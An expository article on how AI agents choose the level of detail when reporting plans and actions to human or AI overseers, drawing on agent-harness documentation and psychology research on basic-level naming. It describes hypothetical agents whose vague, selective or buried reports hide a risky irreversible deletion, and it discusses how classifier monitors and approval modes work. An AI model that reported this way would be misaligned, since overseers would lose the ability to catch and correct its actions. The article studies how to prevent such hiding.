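# Choosing the level of abstraction at which AI agents report plans to overseers

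## Agents, overseers and levels of description

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer or using a web browser. An overseer is a person or second AI system that reads an agent's account of its work and can approve, correct or stop that work. Overseers rarely watch each action as it happens, so they rely on descriptions. The same work has many true descriptions, from a broad goal down to single commands. A description's level of abstraction is how much detail it leaves out. The level matters for safety because overseers can object only to what they can recognise from the description.

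Suppose a company asks an agent to free disk space on one of its servers. The agent finds a large folder of old backups and prepares to delete it. Each of these lines is a true description of what it is doing:

- "Maintain the server."
- "Free up disk space."
- "Delete old backups."
- "Delete last year's backup folder, the only copy of the accounts."
- `rm -r /srv/backups/2025`

The last line is the bare command, which deletes the folder and its contents. Almost any manager would stop the agent if they knew the folder held the only copy of the accounts, but hardly any would stop it if they only read "free up disk space". The deletion is therefore a risky step, meaning an action that the overseer would refuse or question if they knew its relevant features.

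The bare command is the most detailed of the five about the operation itself, giving the program, the option and the exact location. But an overseer can't tell from it that no other copy exists, because that is a fact about the company's other storage. An overseer who keeps asking for more technical detail can therefore end up with the command and still not know the one fact they needed.

### What happens between the task and the report

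A language model, the part of an agent that produces text, cannot run commands itself. The software around it, called the harness, runs them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the contents of a folder. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the text it sent before, and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

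On the company's server, the first call might measure how much space each folder takes up, the next might list the contents of the largest one, and a later one might delete that folder. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, but that the turn always ends with a message to the user. That message can be a single sentence however many calls came before it, as in Bolin's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

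The agent also chooses later actions based on earlier results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for another coding agent, describes three overlapping phases of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again, so it could not have named the files at the start. Similarly, an agent asked to clear a full disk does not know which folder to delete until it has looked. An early plan is therefore vague partly because the agent does not yet know the details, and instructing it to be more specific would not change that.

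The agent can lose detail too. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, both Codex and Claude Code replace the earlier conversation with a condensed version. Anthropic warns that this may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Claude Code can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a helper with a separate conversation, which returns only a summary to the main agent. The main agent may therefore base its closing message on these summaries instead of the full record of the work.

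### Plan, trace, report and action log

An overseer may see up to three texts about the work. The plan is the agent's statement, before it acts, of what it will do. The trace is the running display of steps, reasons and screenshots. The report is the agent's account of its work, usually its final message. The action log is a separate record of the actions taken, written by the harness rather than the agent.

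*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) treats an agent's plan and report as narration, but not its log, because the harness records each call as the model makes it. Overseers can therefore check the agent's account against what it did. In Claude Code, the harness writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's computer. For the disk-space task, this file would contain the delete command with its exact path. It would also show whether the agent had looked for a second copy of the accounts, but if the agent never looked, even a complete log of its actions would not show the danger.

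Agents state plans at more than one level of detail, even within a single session. Some harnesses give the agent a tool for writing a structured task list, such as `update_plan` in Codex, and agents also state plans in ordinary prose. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich observe that the two differ in detail. The agent typically writes a task list early, in terms close to the user's request, such as "check disk usage", "remove unneeded files" and "confirm the result". A prose plan tends to come later, after the agent has read the code, and covers the next few steps in much more detail. Someone who approved the task list has not necessarily approved the steps in the prose plan.

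In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) use "trace" to mean everything a system displays about its progress. A trace mixes levels of description by design. It includes an overview of planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries of groups of actions, citations and screenshots. In Magentic-UI, the browser-operating agent they studied, a user can read each action under a step of the plan or collapse the step and read a summary of its actions. An icon beside an action leads to the matching screenshot.

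What an overseer reads also depends on when they get involved. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, list the roles a person can have: setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring a stream of actions, intervening partway, inspecting the finished product or investigating an incident. Claude Code's settings give overseers several of these roles. In plan mode, the agent explores and proposes a plan without editing source files. In manual mode, it sends an approval request before each file edit or shell command, so the overseer of the disk-space task would see the delete command itself. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a second AI system, reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, so an AI system is the first overseer of most actions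 in those sessions unless the user changes the setting.

The timing of a report matters most when the action cannot be undone, because even a perfectly written report cannot save accounts that the agent has already deleted. Zhu and Cai write that if an agent commits an irreversible action before it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control". Claude Code copies files before it edits them and can restore them afterwards, but this protection does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases.

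### Kind, part and purpose

"Abstraction" covers three different scales, and the information a description loses depends on which scale the writer moves up. The five descriptions of the disk-space task, from maintenance at the top to the command at the bottom, only appear to lie on a single scale.

An agent's action can be described more abstractly in three ways. The first is by kind. Deleting a backup folder is a kind of deletion, and a deletion is a kind of file operation. Each broader description refers to the same event but omits features that distinguish it from others. (Psychologists have found that people naming things prefer a middle level of this hierarchy, called the basic level.) The second is by part. The command is part of a step, and the step is part of a task, so each higher level replaces several events with a larger one that contains them. The third is by purpose. The agent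 deletes the folder to free space, and frees space to keep the server running.

Computer scientists met the difference between kind and part when they tried to make machines infer a person's plan from their actions. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, calls the two hierarchies "interrelated but separate" and complains that work on planning often confuses them. Kautz's notation makes the difference visible. Applied to the server, it gives:

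`DeleteBackup(x) ⊃ Delete(x)`

`FreeSpaceByDeleting(x) ⊃ Measure(s1(x)) ∧ Delete(s2(x))`

The sign ⊃ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". In the line about kind, x is the same event on both sides, and any x that is a deletion of a backup is also a deletion. In the line about parts, s1(x) and s2(x) are other events, the steps that make up x. *Event structure in perception and conception* (Zacks and Tversky, 2001) draws the same distinction in psychology, between taxonomies, which sort events by kind, and partonomies, which divide them into parts.

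One of Kautz's examples resembles the server case. A user can rename a file by copying it under a new name and deleting the original, or modify a file by making a backup copy, editing the original and deleting the backup. An observer who sees only the delete command cannot tell which plan it belongs to. The higher-level description can be ambiguous too. A single move command can also rename a file, so someone who hears only that the agent "renamed the file" does not know whether it deleted anything. Likewise, an agent can free disk space by compressing files or moving them elsewhere, and "free up disk space" describes these harmless methods as accurately as the ruinous one.

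Not every part of a task is a means to its end, so being part of a task needs to be distinguished from serving its purpose. Measuring disk usage is part of the job of freeing space, but the agent frees space by deleting, not by measuring. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), a formal framework for modelling strategic situations, treats this "by" as a separate relation, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. According to the paper, the relation is independent of any sorting of actions into families and categories. It also doesn't generally form a single tree. One goal can have several means, and one action can serve several goals. For example, deleting an old backup might free space, satisfy a rule about how long to keep records, or destroy evidence. An agent that describes its work by purpose therefore has to choose which purpose to name.

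Designers of control rooms have struggled with a similar mixture. The "abstraction hierarchy" that the engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed for industrial plant operators' displays combines means-end levels with part-whole levels. *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* argues, with examples from power plants, that the scheme has methodological and conceptual problems.

The confusion matters for an agent's report because "write it at a higher level" can mean three things. The agent could name a more general kind of action, as in "I removed some files", without identifying them. It could combine the parts into a larger task, as in "I cleaned up the backup area and checked the result", which no longer shows the deletion as a separate event. Or it could give a higher-level purpose, as in "I freed disk space", which leaves out how it did so.

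A kind of action can also be described more specifically in several ways. Deletions, for example, differ by folder, size, date, and whether another copy survives. The bare command specifies the exact location but not whether there is another copy, which is what the overseer needed to know.

### Detail and selection

An agent writing a report chooses which events to mention as well as how much detail to give about them. The agent on the server might report that it measured usage in fourteen folders, compressed 340 log files, emptied the package manager's cache and brought the disk from 97 to 61 per cent full. Every figure in this report is correct, but it does not mention the backup folder. "I deleted some old data" is much vaguer, but it would at least tell the overseer about a deletion they could ask about.

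*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in real reports, between what a report never mentions and what it mentions in too little detail to answer questions about it. Two of its cases come from work on Django, a widely used framework for building websites. In one, the agent identified a risk that some users who changed their password and then connected from another device would get a server error instead of a normal logout, but its progress reports did not convey this condition. In the other, the agent had written two test scripts with different jobs, and its report mentioned a test with a fake database program without identifying the scripts or explaining what each did.

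These problems therefore need different remedies. Telling an agent to describe every action more precisely would improve "I deleted some old data", but it would make the report on the log files longer without making it less misleading.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that displays must summarise agents' goals, current state, recent actions and pending decisions at levels people can assess quickly, because human attention is scarce. One supervisor may have several agents running continuously, and no display can present their long sequences of decisions in full. Some selection is therefore unavoidable, and a person or program makes it before the overseer reads the summary.

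### Hidden steps and buried steps

Zhu and Cai point out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument (a value the agent passes to a command, such as a folder name), while an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. In studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, full lists of steps likewise overwhelmed readers, while summaries could hide errors.

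The two failures have different causes. If the company's manager approves "free up disk space", the text doesn't mention the deletion of the accounts, so even a careful reader would miss it. If the manager instead scrolls through three hundred commands and the deletion is number 214, between two routine removals of temporary files, the text includes it but the manager is no longer paying attention. Shortening the text makes a step less likely to be buried but more likely to be hidden, and lengthening it does the reverse.

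Even a manager who stops at command 214 and reads it carefully sees only a path and an instruction to remove it. The command doesn't show whether the accounts exist anywhere else, so the manager has to know that already or think to ask.

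## Experiments on the level at which people name things and actions

People can name the same thing at several levels of abstraction. A seat in a kitchen can be called furniture, a chair or a kitchen chair, and almost everyone says "chair". Psychologists have measured this preference since the 1970s, first for objects and later for actions, and have found that people also tend to recognise things fastest under the name they prefer. That makes the preferred level an obvious default for an agent's reports. However, none of the experiments tested whether people could spot a dangerous action, such as deleting accounts, so they are much better evidence of how easily an overseer can read a report than of whether the overseer would catch such an action.

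### Furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) report the twelve experiments on which most later work builds. They started from two competing demands on a category. Narrow categories tell people more about each member, while broad ones save them from keeping track of differences that don't matter. Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization*, later described the aim as "maximum information with the least cognitive effort". A good compromise is possible because attributes come in bundles. Creatures with feathers usually have wings too, so anyone who knows that something is a bird can predict a lot about it. Rosch and colleagues expected each hierarchy to have one level, the basic level, where categories are as broad as they can be while their members still share such a bundle. (Category utility, a later formula, turns this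 compromise into a number.)

The researchers chose nine hierarchies of common things, with 90 names in all. Under "furniture", for example, came "chair", "table" and "lamp", and under "chair" came "kitchen chair" and "living room chair". In the first experiment, 200 students each saw nine names from a single level and had 90 seconds per name to write down attributes. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. These are the counts for five of the hierarchies, with averages for the middle and narrow names:

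| Hierarchy | Broad name | Middle names | Narrow names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Clothing | 3 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Vehicle | 4 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| Fruit | 7 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| Bird | 11 | 14.7 | 15.3 |

Students found little to write about furniture because lamps, tables and chairs have little in common. When seven judges struck out every attribute that was not true of the whole class, none remained for furniture, but chairs all have a seat, legs, a back and the same use. Kitchen chairs and living room chairs both have all of these attributes, so the narrower names added few new ones, nearly all of them adjectives.

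The pattern is clearer for some categories than for others. After the judges' corrections, names such as "car" averaged 11.7 attributes and names such as "sports car" averaged 16.8, a substantial gain. Birds broke the pattern in a different way. The researchers had expected "sparrow" and "eagle" to be basic, following anthropologists' work on folk names for plants, but their students already listed 11 attributes for "bird" and few more for any particular kind of bird. The same happened with trees and fish. For these students, "bird" was the basic level, an early sign that the level depends on what people know.

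Two other kinds of measurement pointed to the same level. Students wrote down the muscle movements they make when using each thing, such as bending the knees just before sitting. A movement counted only if at least four people put it at the same point in the sequence. Students agreed on one movement for furniture, an average of 11.7 for names such as "chair", and 12.3 for names such as "kitchen chair". The researchers also laid outlines of pictured objects over each other and computed the overlap. In 15 of 16 categories, objects of the same basic kind, such as two shirts, overlapped more than objects that shared only a broad category, such as a shirt and a shoe. Overlap increased again for narrower categories, but by less.

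Shell commands have no shape, and people don't use them with characteristic body movements. Rosch and colleagues limited their claims to concrete objects for much the same reason, noting that the hand movements people make with a rectangle of paper are not the function of a cheque. Shape and movement are half of what makes "chair" a basic-level category, and neither has a counterpart in an agent's work. Only the evidence from attributes, recognition and naming could carry over.

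In a recognition experiment, 45 students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later, and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. When they did match, students took an average of 535 milliseconds to respond to names such as "chair", 591 to names such as "furniture" and 659 to names such as "kitchen chair".

Another experiment comes closer to an overseer's work, because people had to find something in a cluttered display. Eighty students saw each card for a fifth of a second behind a patchy mask and said which side of it held a picture of an object. They were right 81 per cent of the time with no hint, 90 per cent with a basic name as a hint, and 88 per cent with a narrow name. With a broad name they were right 69 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different from having no hint. By analogy, telling a reviewer to watch for "file operations" might prepare them no better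 than telling them nothing. But the students knew that every card held a target, while a reviewer scrolling through three hundred commands doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

The naming results were the most lopsided. Students wrote names under pictures, and in one version the packet held all 54 pictures, including both a kitchen chair and a living room chair. The students used basic names 530 times out of 540, even though "chair" does not distinguish those two pictures. They had the vocabulary to be more specific, since other students from the same population made almost no mistakes when they matched narrow names to pictures of artefacts. However, nobody was going to act on the names, so a vague answer had no consequences for the writer. The experiment therefore shows what people write by default, not what they would write for a reader who needs the distinction, as an overseer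 reading an agent's report may.

Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, examined why the middle, or basic, level carries so much information. They took the attribute lists from the 1976 study and separated parts, such as legs and handles, from the other attributes. Parts made up 20 per cent of the attributes of broad categories, 64 per cent at the basic level and 60 per cent below it. They argue that parts are so informative because a part's name covers both appearance and function. A handle is long, thin and about the size of a hand, and it is for grasping. Someone who knows an object's parts can therefore work out a good deal about what it does. Parts are probably not the whole explanation, since later experiments suggested that a basic level can form without them. Events also have parts, the actions that make them up, and this gave researchers a way to look for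 a basic level in what people do.

### Whether actions have a basic level

Ordinary conversation suggests that people prefer a middle level of detail when they name actions. Morris and Murphy (1990), in *Converging operations on a basic level in event taxonomies*, imagine an acquaintance describing her plans for the day. If she says she will take a shower, have breakfast and play tennis, nobody is puzzled. If she says she will perform hygienic activities, eat a meal and play a sport, she sounds evasive. If she says she will take a cold shower and play Canadian doubles, the listener wonders why she mentions those details.

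Rifkin (1985), in *Evidence of a basic level in event taxonomies*, systematically tested whether event categories have a basic level. In two preliminary tasks, he asked people for related kinds of events and built nine hierarchies from their answers, such as entertainment, movies and horror movies. In a third task, people listed attributes for events at each level. They listed significantly more for the middle level than for the top, but not significantly more for the bottom level than for the middle. They also listed more concrete features of the event at the middle and bottom levels, and relatively more attributes about people and actions at the top.

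Morris and Murphy extended Rifkin's hierarchies and asked 35 students to list the actions that make up each event, with two minutes per event. Four judges then corrected the lists. The average numbers of actions for some of the hierarchies, and for all nine together, were:

| Hierarchy, with an example | Broad name | Middle names | Narrow names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment: movies, horror movies | 2.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
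| Housework: sweeping, sweeping the floor | 2.5 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Shopping: food shopping, shopping for fruit | 11.8 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
| Crime: assault, mugging | 1.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| All nine | 4.6 | 11.9 | 12.3 |

The averages look just like the ones for furniture, but they depend heavily on the judges' corrections. Before correction, the averages were 6.1, 8.0 and 8.4, so the increase from broad to middle was about two actions instead of seven. The judges had good reasons to correct the lists. Some students had listed "swimming" as a part of sports, when it is an example of a sport. Others had left out steps that seemed too obvious, listing "get a weapon" for assault but not for assault with a deadly weapon. Still, one of the four judges was an author of the study, and the raw lists alone would be much weaker evidence for a basic level of events.

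As with the omitted weapon, people writing reports leave out a step when they think the name already implies it, but the reader may not infer it. Readers can also infer too much, because a variety of an event may not include all the usual steps. The judges agreed that washing one's hands normally involves soap, but that washing them quickly need not. Similarly, if an agent reports a "quick backup", the overseer should not assume that the agent checked the copy.

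Crime was the only harmful activity among the nine, and it had the fewest actions at the middle level. Students and judges agreed on sixteen steps for going to the movies but only about five for murder and assault. The likely reason for the difference is that attackers lack the routine that moviegoers follow. If so, readers would learn less about what happened from the ordinary name for a harmful act than from the ordinary name for a harmless one, but two crimes are too few to support a general claim.

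Another of Morris and Murphy's experiments went against the theory. Sixteen students read pairs of short stories about events and rated their similarity from 1 to 9. The researchers measured how distinct each level was by subtracting the similarity of events across categories from the similarity within them. An earlier study using pictures of artificial objects had found the largest difference at the basic level, where ratings fell from 6.91 for objects of the same basic kind to 2.85 for objects that shared only a broad category. For events, the difference was largest at the broad level, at 2.97, compared with 1.56 at the middle level and 1.71 at the narrow level. A second group rated the names of the events without reading stories and produced the same pattern.

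Morris and Murphy explain this in terms of goals. Going to a movie and going to the theatre involve different actions, but they seem alike because people do both to have fun. Similarly, an overseer who thinks of compressing log files and deleting backups as ways to free disk space may see the two as more alike than they are.

A timed test gave mixed support. Sixteen students read the name of an event, then an action such as screaming during the scary parts, and decided whether the action belonged to the event. They averaged 1,281 milliseconds for middle names, 1,305 for narrow names and 1,481 for broad ones. They were reliably faster with middle names than with broad ones, but the small difference between middle and narrow names was not reliable. The researchers also had trouble finding actions that clearly did not belong to an event. When they paired an action with a closely related but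 supposedly wrong event, students rejected the pairing only about half the time. Many actions fit several events, as the delete command did in Kautz's example.

Finally, 40 students named the events in the stories. They used middle names 350 times, narrow names 193 times and broad names 33 times. Unlike the students who named pictures, they adjusted to the context. When a set included several stories of the same middle kind, so that "movies" no longer distinguished them, the students used narrow names more often, 130 times out of 288, compared with 140 for middle names. Afterwards they rated how appropriate each name was on a scale of 1 to 10, and gave narrow names 9.41 and middle names 8.02, even though they had mostly written middle names. The names people write are therefore a poor guide to the names they would accept as best, and an agent that copied people's writing habits would often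 be vaguer than its readers would like.

The participants in these studies read about routines that any American student knows. The preferred level may also differ between languages. *Specificity at the basic level in event taxonomies* describes Maniq, a language of southern Thailand whose basic verbs for eating and drinking are highly specific. Unfamiliarity with the activity can't explain the difference, since everybody eats. Teams that run servers also have their own vocabulary, and none of these experiments identified the basic level for server work.

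### Purpose and mechanics

Morris and Murphy studied only kinds of events. They left open whether a basic level exists when people break an event into parts or arrange actions by goal, the other two ways an agent can make its report more abstract. The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner address goals in a separate theory, action identification theory, which they set out in full in 1987. According to Morris and Murphy, one of its starting points is that a person can see the same action as pressing buttons, making a phone call or initiating a friendship.

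According to the theory, people keep one such description in mind while they act and use it to guide the action. When the action goes smoothly, they tend to think of it in terms of its purpose. When they run into difficulty, they think about its mechanics instead, because a description like "initiating a friendship" doesn't help someone who can't get the phone to work. In one test, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues gave coffee drinkers either an ordinary cup or a heavy, unwieldy one. Those with the unwieldy cup favoured descriptions of the movements, such as lifting the cup to their lips, more than the others did.

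If agents picked up this habit from human writing, their reports would have detail in the wrong places. Deleting a folder takes one short command and almost never fails, so the agent would describe it by its purpose, as freeing space. Repairing a configuration file might take forty attempts and do no harm, but the agent would describe the mechanics in full. Because difficulty and danger are separate, a report whose detail depends on difficulty can give too little detail about a dangerous action that was easy to carry out. This is only a prediction, since the theory concerns people's thoughts about their own actions, and the coffee drinkers were not writing for an overseer.

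### What readers remember

An overseer often reads a report and makes a decision later, so it matters which level they remember. In *The Basic-Level Convergence Effect in Memory Distortions*, Pansky and Koriat (2004) gave 60 students a 133-word story about a girl's day. They varied the level at which the story named nine key items. For example, some students read that the girl's jeans were stained, some that her pants were, and some that her clothes were. Half the students took a memory test ten minutes later, and the other half took it a week later.

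Ten minutes after reading a story, students had replaced more than a third of the narrow terms they recalled, and more than a third of the broad ones, with basic-level terms. Both "jeans" and "clothes" became "pants". After a week, the level of the word in the story no longer measurably affected the level students recalled, and they mostly gave the basic term. When the test offered all three words to choose from, the shift toward basic terms was weaker but still significant after a week.

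Guessing does not seem to explain this. In a second experiment, with sentences that gave fewer clues, a control group that had not read the story named something of the right general kind 7 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for students tested soon after reading. The drift also persisted when students could skip questions and lost points for wrong answers.

Both directions of drift could matter to an overseer. A manager who reads that the agent will delete "last year's backup folder, the only copy of the accounts" may remember a week later that it was going to delete a backup. Precise wording is therefore most useful when the manager decides straight after reading. Conversely, a manager who reads that the agent "tidied some files" may later remember something more definite than the report contained. Twelve of the students provided enough data to compare confidence, and for broad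 terms they were more confident in the basic word they had wrongly chosen (68 per cent) than in the correct one (61 per cent). The group was small and the story items were objects, not actions, but the result gives overseers a reason to return to the original text before relying on their memory of it.

### Readers with expertise

One participant in the 1976 study was a former airplane mechanic. For most students "airplane" was a basic category, and they listed few attributes for it, but the mechanic could list many and described different movements for the engines of different planes. The other students pictured planes from above or from the side, while the mechanic pictured the undersides and engines. Rosch and colleagues concluded that the basic level depends both on how attributes cluster in the world and on how much of that structure a person knows.

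Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested the idea with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, each with at least ten years' experience. Nobody was an expert in both, so each participant could be tested as an expert on one animal and a novice on the other. Outside their own field, they listed many new features for "dog" or "bird" and far fewer for a particular breed or species, as Rosch's students had. Within their field, they listed almost as many new features for a narrow category such as "robin" as for a basic one such as "bird". In a timed test, they also recognised animals in their own field as quickly by the narrow name as by the basic one.

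In the naming test, expertise alone did not determine how specific a name people gave. Bird experts gave the species for 74 per cent of bird pictures, but dog experts gave the breed for only 40 per cent of dog pictures. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that the difference comes from what each group does. Birdwatchers practise identifying species at a glance, whereas dog experts train, groom and breed dogs of one or two breeds, and only one of them had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures. When listing features, bird experts stood out from novices in their knowledge of behaviour, such as feeding and habitat, while dog experts stood out in their knowledge of body parts.

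Johnson and Mervis (1997) compared people with different levels of expertise in songbirds. With greater expertise, finer categories gained more of the advantages of a basic level, while the ordinary basic level kept its own. Experts can therefore use both levels easily.

The right level for a report therefore depends on the topic, even for one reader. The company's manager may know the accounts thoroughly and know very little about storage. "The 2025 general ledger" would be a quick and precise name for that manager, while the folder's path would mean nothing. The reverse would be true for a storage engineer. An agent writing for the manager should be specific about the accounts and plain about the disk, which a single setting for "more detail" or "less detail" can't achieve. Researchers have since tried fitting explanations of plans to what the reader knows, which tests the idea more directly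 than the bird-naming experiments did.

### Vision-language models

Agents learn to write from human text, so they may have inherited human naming habits. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested whether two small open models that take both images and text, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D, tend to use basic-level names as people do. They showed each model 28,250 pictures from 565 categories and asked it to describe the main subject in minimal words. They counted an answer as basic if it contained the dataset's word for the object.

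Llama used that word for 60 per cent of the pictures and Molmo for 52 per cent. Sawyer and colleagues then asked the models to name the relevant kind of expert, claim to be one and describe the picture again. The figures fell to 54 and 49 per cent. The researchers interpret this as the same shift that Tanaka and Taylor found in people.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Rosch's students used basic names about 98 per cent of the time, far above 52 per cent. Matching words also does not distinguish a narrower name from a synonym or a plain mistake, because all three count as a failure to use the basic word. In the expert condition, the models had to use part of their 30-token limit (a token is a word or a piece of one) to introduce themselves, which may account for some of the drop.

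The wording of the request matters more for agents. Without the instruction to be brief, the models often wrote several sentences, and the researchers could no longer find a clear preference for one level. One description began with an "Air Canada passenger plane" and later called it "the plane". Agents' reports are usually long too, and they mix levels in the same way. The experiment also used photographs of single objects and models much weaker than those that now run as agents, so it is weak evidence of how a current agent would describe a deletion.

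### Ordinary names and unusual actions

All this supports a modest default of calling ordinary actions by their ordinary names in agents' reports. Most managers will probably understand "I deleted a backup folder" faster than "I performed a file operation", and learn more from it. The default only covers which category to use when naming an action, not how many commands to combine into one step or which of several purposes to mention.

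A basic name is informative because it brings to mind what the members of a category usually share, but this also means it can mislead readers about an unusual member. Backups are usually spare copies, so a manager who reads "backup" will assume that the original exists somewhere else. The folder on the server is dangerous because there is no other copy. The more a reader relies on the ordinary name, the more confident they will be in the false assumption.

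Tanaka and Taylor describe an experiment by Murphy and Brownell (1985), in which people confirmed that a penguin was a penguin faster than they confirmed that it was a bird. Penguins look so unlike other birds that the narrower name works better. An agent could likewise use ordinary names for typical actions and a more specific description for any action that differs from its type in a way that matters. On the server, it would write "the only copy of the accounts" instead of "an old backup". To find this out, the agent would first have to search the company's other storage, because a folder that holds the only copy looks the same as any other backup.

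## Formal models of the most informative level

The naming experiments did not cover server commands, so an agent cannot use them to work out which name for its action is the basic one. It could do so with a formula that computed the preferred level from a list of categories and their features. Psychologists have proposed several such formulas, and cognitive scientists have built a related model of how speakers choose between words like "dog" and "dalmatian". Both approaches usually give the middle level the highest score. The arithmetic shows why, and also how the best-scoring description can leave out the fact an overseer most needs.

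### Cue validity

Rosch and colleagues suggested that basic categories are the ones with the highest cue validity. Cue validity is the probability, P(c|f), that something with feature f belongs to category c. For example, the cue validity of wings for "bird" is the probability that something with wings is a bird.

In 1982, Gregory Murphy pointed out a flaw in using cue validity to predict which category name people prefer. Every bird is an animal, so something with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The same is true of any feature and any pair of nested categories. The broadest category therefore always has the highest cue validity, or ties for it, yet people rarely prefer the broadest name. *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) starts from this flaw.

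Category validity reverses this probability. It is P(f|c), the chance that a member of the category has the feature. It tends to be highest for the narrowest categories, because their members vary less. A robin, for example, is more likely to be able to fly than a bird in general. An agent that maximised category validity would therefore always give the most specific description it had, whereas one that maximised cue validity would call everything a file operation.

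### Category utility

Corter and Gluck's own measure, category utility, is based on how much a category name helps a listener guess an object's features. Suppose a listener must guess whether an object has a feature, knowing only that the feature occurs with probability P(f). Experiments on probability learning suggest that people guess "yes" about as often as the feature occurs. The probability that the object has the feature and the listener guesses "yes" is then P(f) × P(f), or P(f)².

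Now suppose someone tells the listener that the object belongs to category c. The listener guesses "yes" with probability P(f|c), and the chance of correctly guessing the feature becomes P(f|c)². The gain from the name is the difference between the two squares. Since the listener hears the name only when the object is a c, Corter and Gluck multiply the gain by P(c), the share of objects in the category, and then add up the gains for all features:

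`CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]`

Their example is the tabloid newspaper. All newspapers use black ink, so the name "tabloid" doesn't help anyone guess the ink colour. It does help in guessing whether the cover has pictures, because 90 per cent of tabloids have them compared with 60 per cent of all newspapers. If a third of newspapers are tabloids, the category utility of "tabloid" is 0.33 × (0.9² − 0.6²), or about 0.15.

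The formula penalises narrow categories through P(c), because a name that rarely applies rarely helps, and broad ones through P(f|c)², because their members have less in common. Corter and Gluck's information-theoretic version measures how much a name reduces uncertainty, and it ranks categories almost identically. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of categorisation on the same idea. The theory explains the results of several classic experiments at least as well as older theories, but those experiments tested how people sort new examples, not which level they prefer.

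### A worked example

An invented example has eight equally common actions. Four are file operations, two of those are deletions, and one of the deletions removes the only copy of something. The actions have five possible features. All four file operations act on the local disk. Both deletions remove data, free up space and are irreversible. The fifth feature, "only copy", applies to just one action.

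For "deletion", P(c) is 2/8, or 0.25. All deletions act on the local disk, compared with half of all actions, which gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The three features that both deletions share each give 1 − 0.0625, for a total of 2.81. Half of the deletions remove an only copy, compared with one action in eight, which gives 0.25 − 0.016 = 0.23. The sum is 3.80, and multiplying it by 0.25 gives a category utility of 0.95. The same steps for the other descriptions, along with the two simpler measures averaged over the five features, give:

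| Description | Cue validity | Category validity | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| File operation | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Deletion of the only copy | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Cue validity is highest at the top level, category validity at the bottom and category utility in the middle. But "deletion" scores highest almost entirely because of the first four features. The "only copy" feature contributes just 0.06 to its total score of 0.95. An overseer who reads "deletion" can infer that data will be permanently lost, but has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether another copy exists.

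Without the factor P(c), the narrow description "deletion of the only copy" would win with a score of 4.55, compared with 3.80 for "deletion". Multiplying by P(c) makes sense for a language community deciding which words are worth having, and Corter and Gluck present their measure as an account of which categories survive in a culture. But an agent writing a report already knows which action it is about to take, so the action's rarity is a poor reason to describe it vaguely.

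### How well category utility predicts the data

Corter and Gluck tested the formula on three of Rosch's hierarchies (furniture, fruit and musical instruments), using attribute lists that Tversky and Hemenway had published. For furniture, middle categories such as "chair" had an average utility of 1.54, compared with 0.84 for narrower categories. Across the three hierarchies, all nine middle categories had higher utility than the categories directly above and below them.

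The broad names could not have scored highest in this test. Every object in the furniture set was furniture, for example, so the word gave the listener no information and scored zero. Corter and Gluck therefore repeated the analysis with an artificial second group of objects that shared no features with the first. The middle names now scored highest in only five of nine cases: all three for furniture, two for instruments and none for fruit. When the second group shared two features with fruit, "apple" and "peach" scored highest again.

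The best name for an action therefore depends on what else the listener might have expected. This makes it harder to write a reporting rule, because the same deletion could have one best name on a server that mostly stores files and another on a server that mostly sends e-mail.

The formula did better on artificial objects, whose features experimenters could control. It gave the highest score to the basic level in all four hierarchies from two earlier studies, though in one hierarchy another level tied with it. In a study of imaginary tools, for example, people took 678 milliseconds to confirm a middle-level name, 723 for a narrow one and 879 for a broad one. The formula's utilities for these levels were 0.47, 0.30 and 0.31. It identified the fastest level but did not predict that people would be so much slower to confirm broad names than narrow ones.

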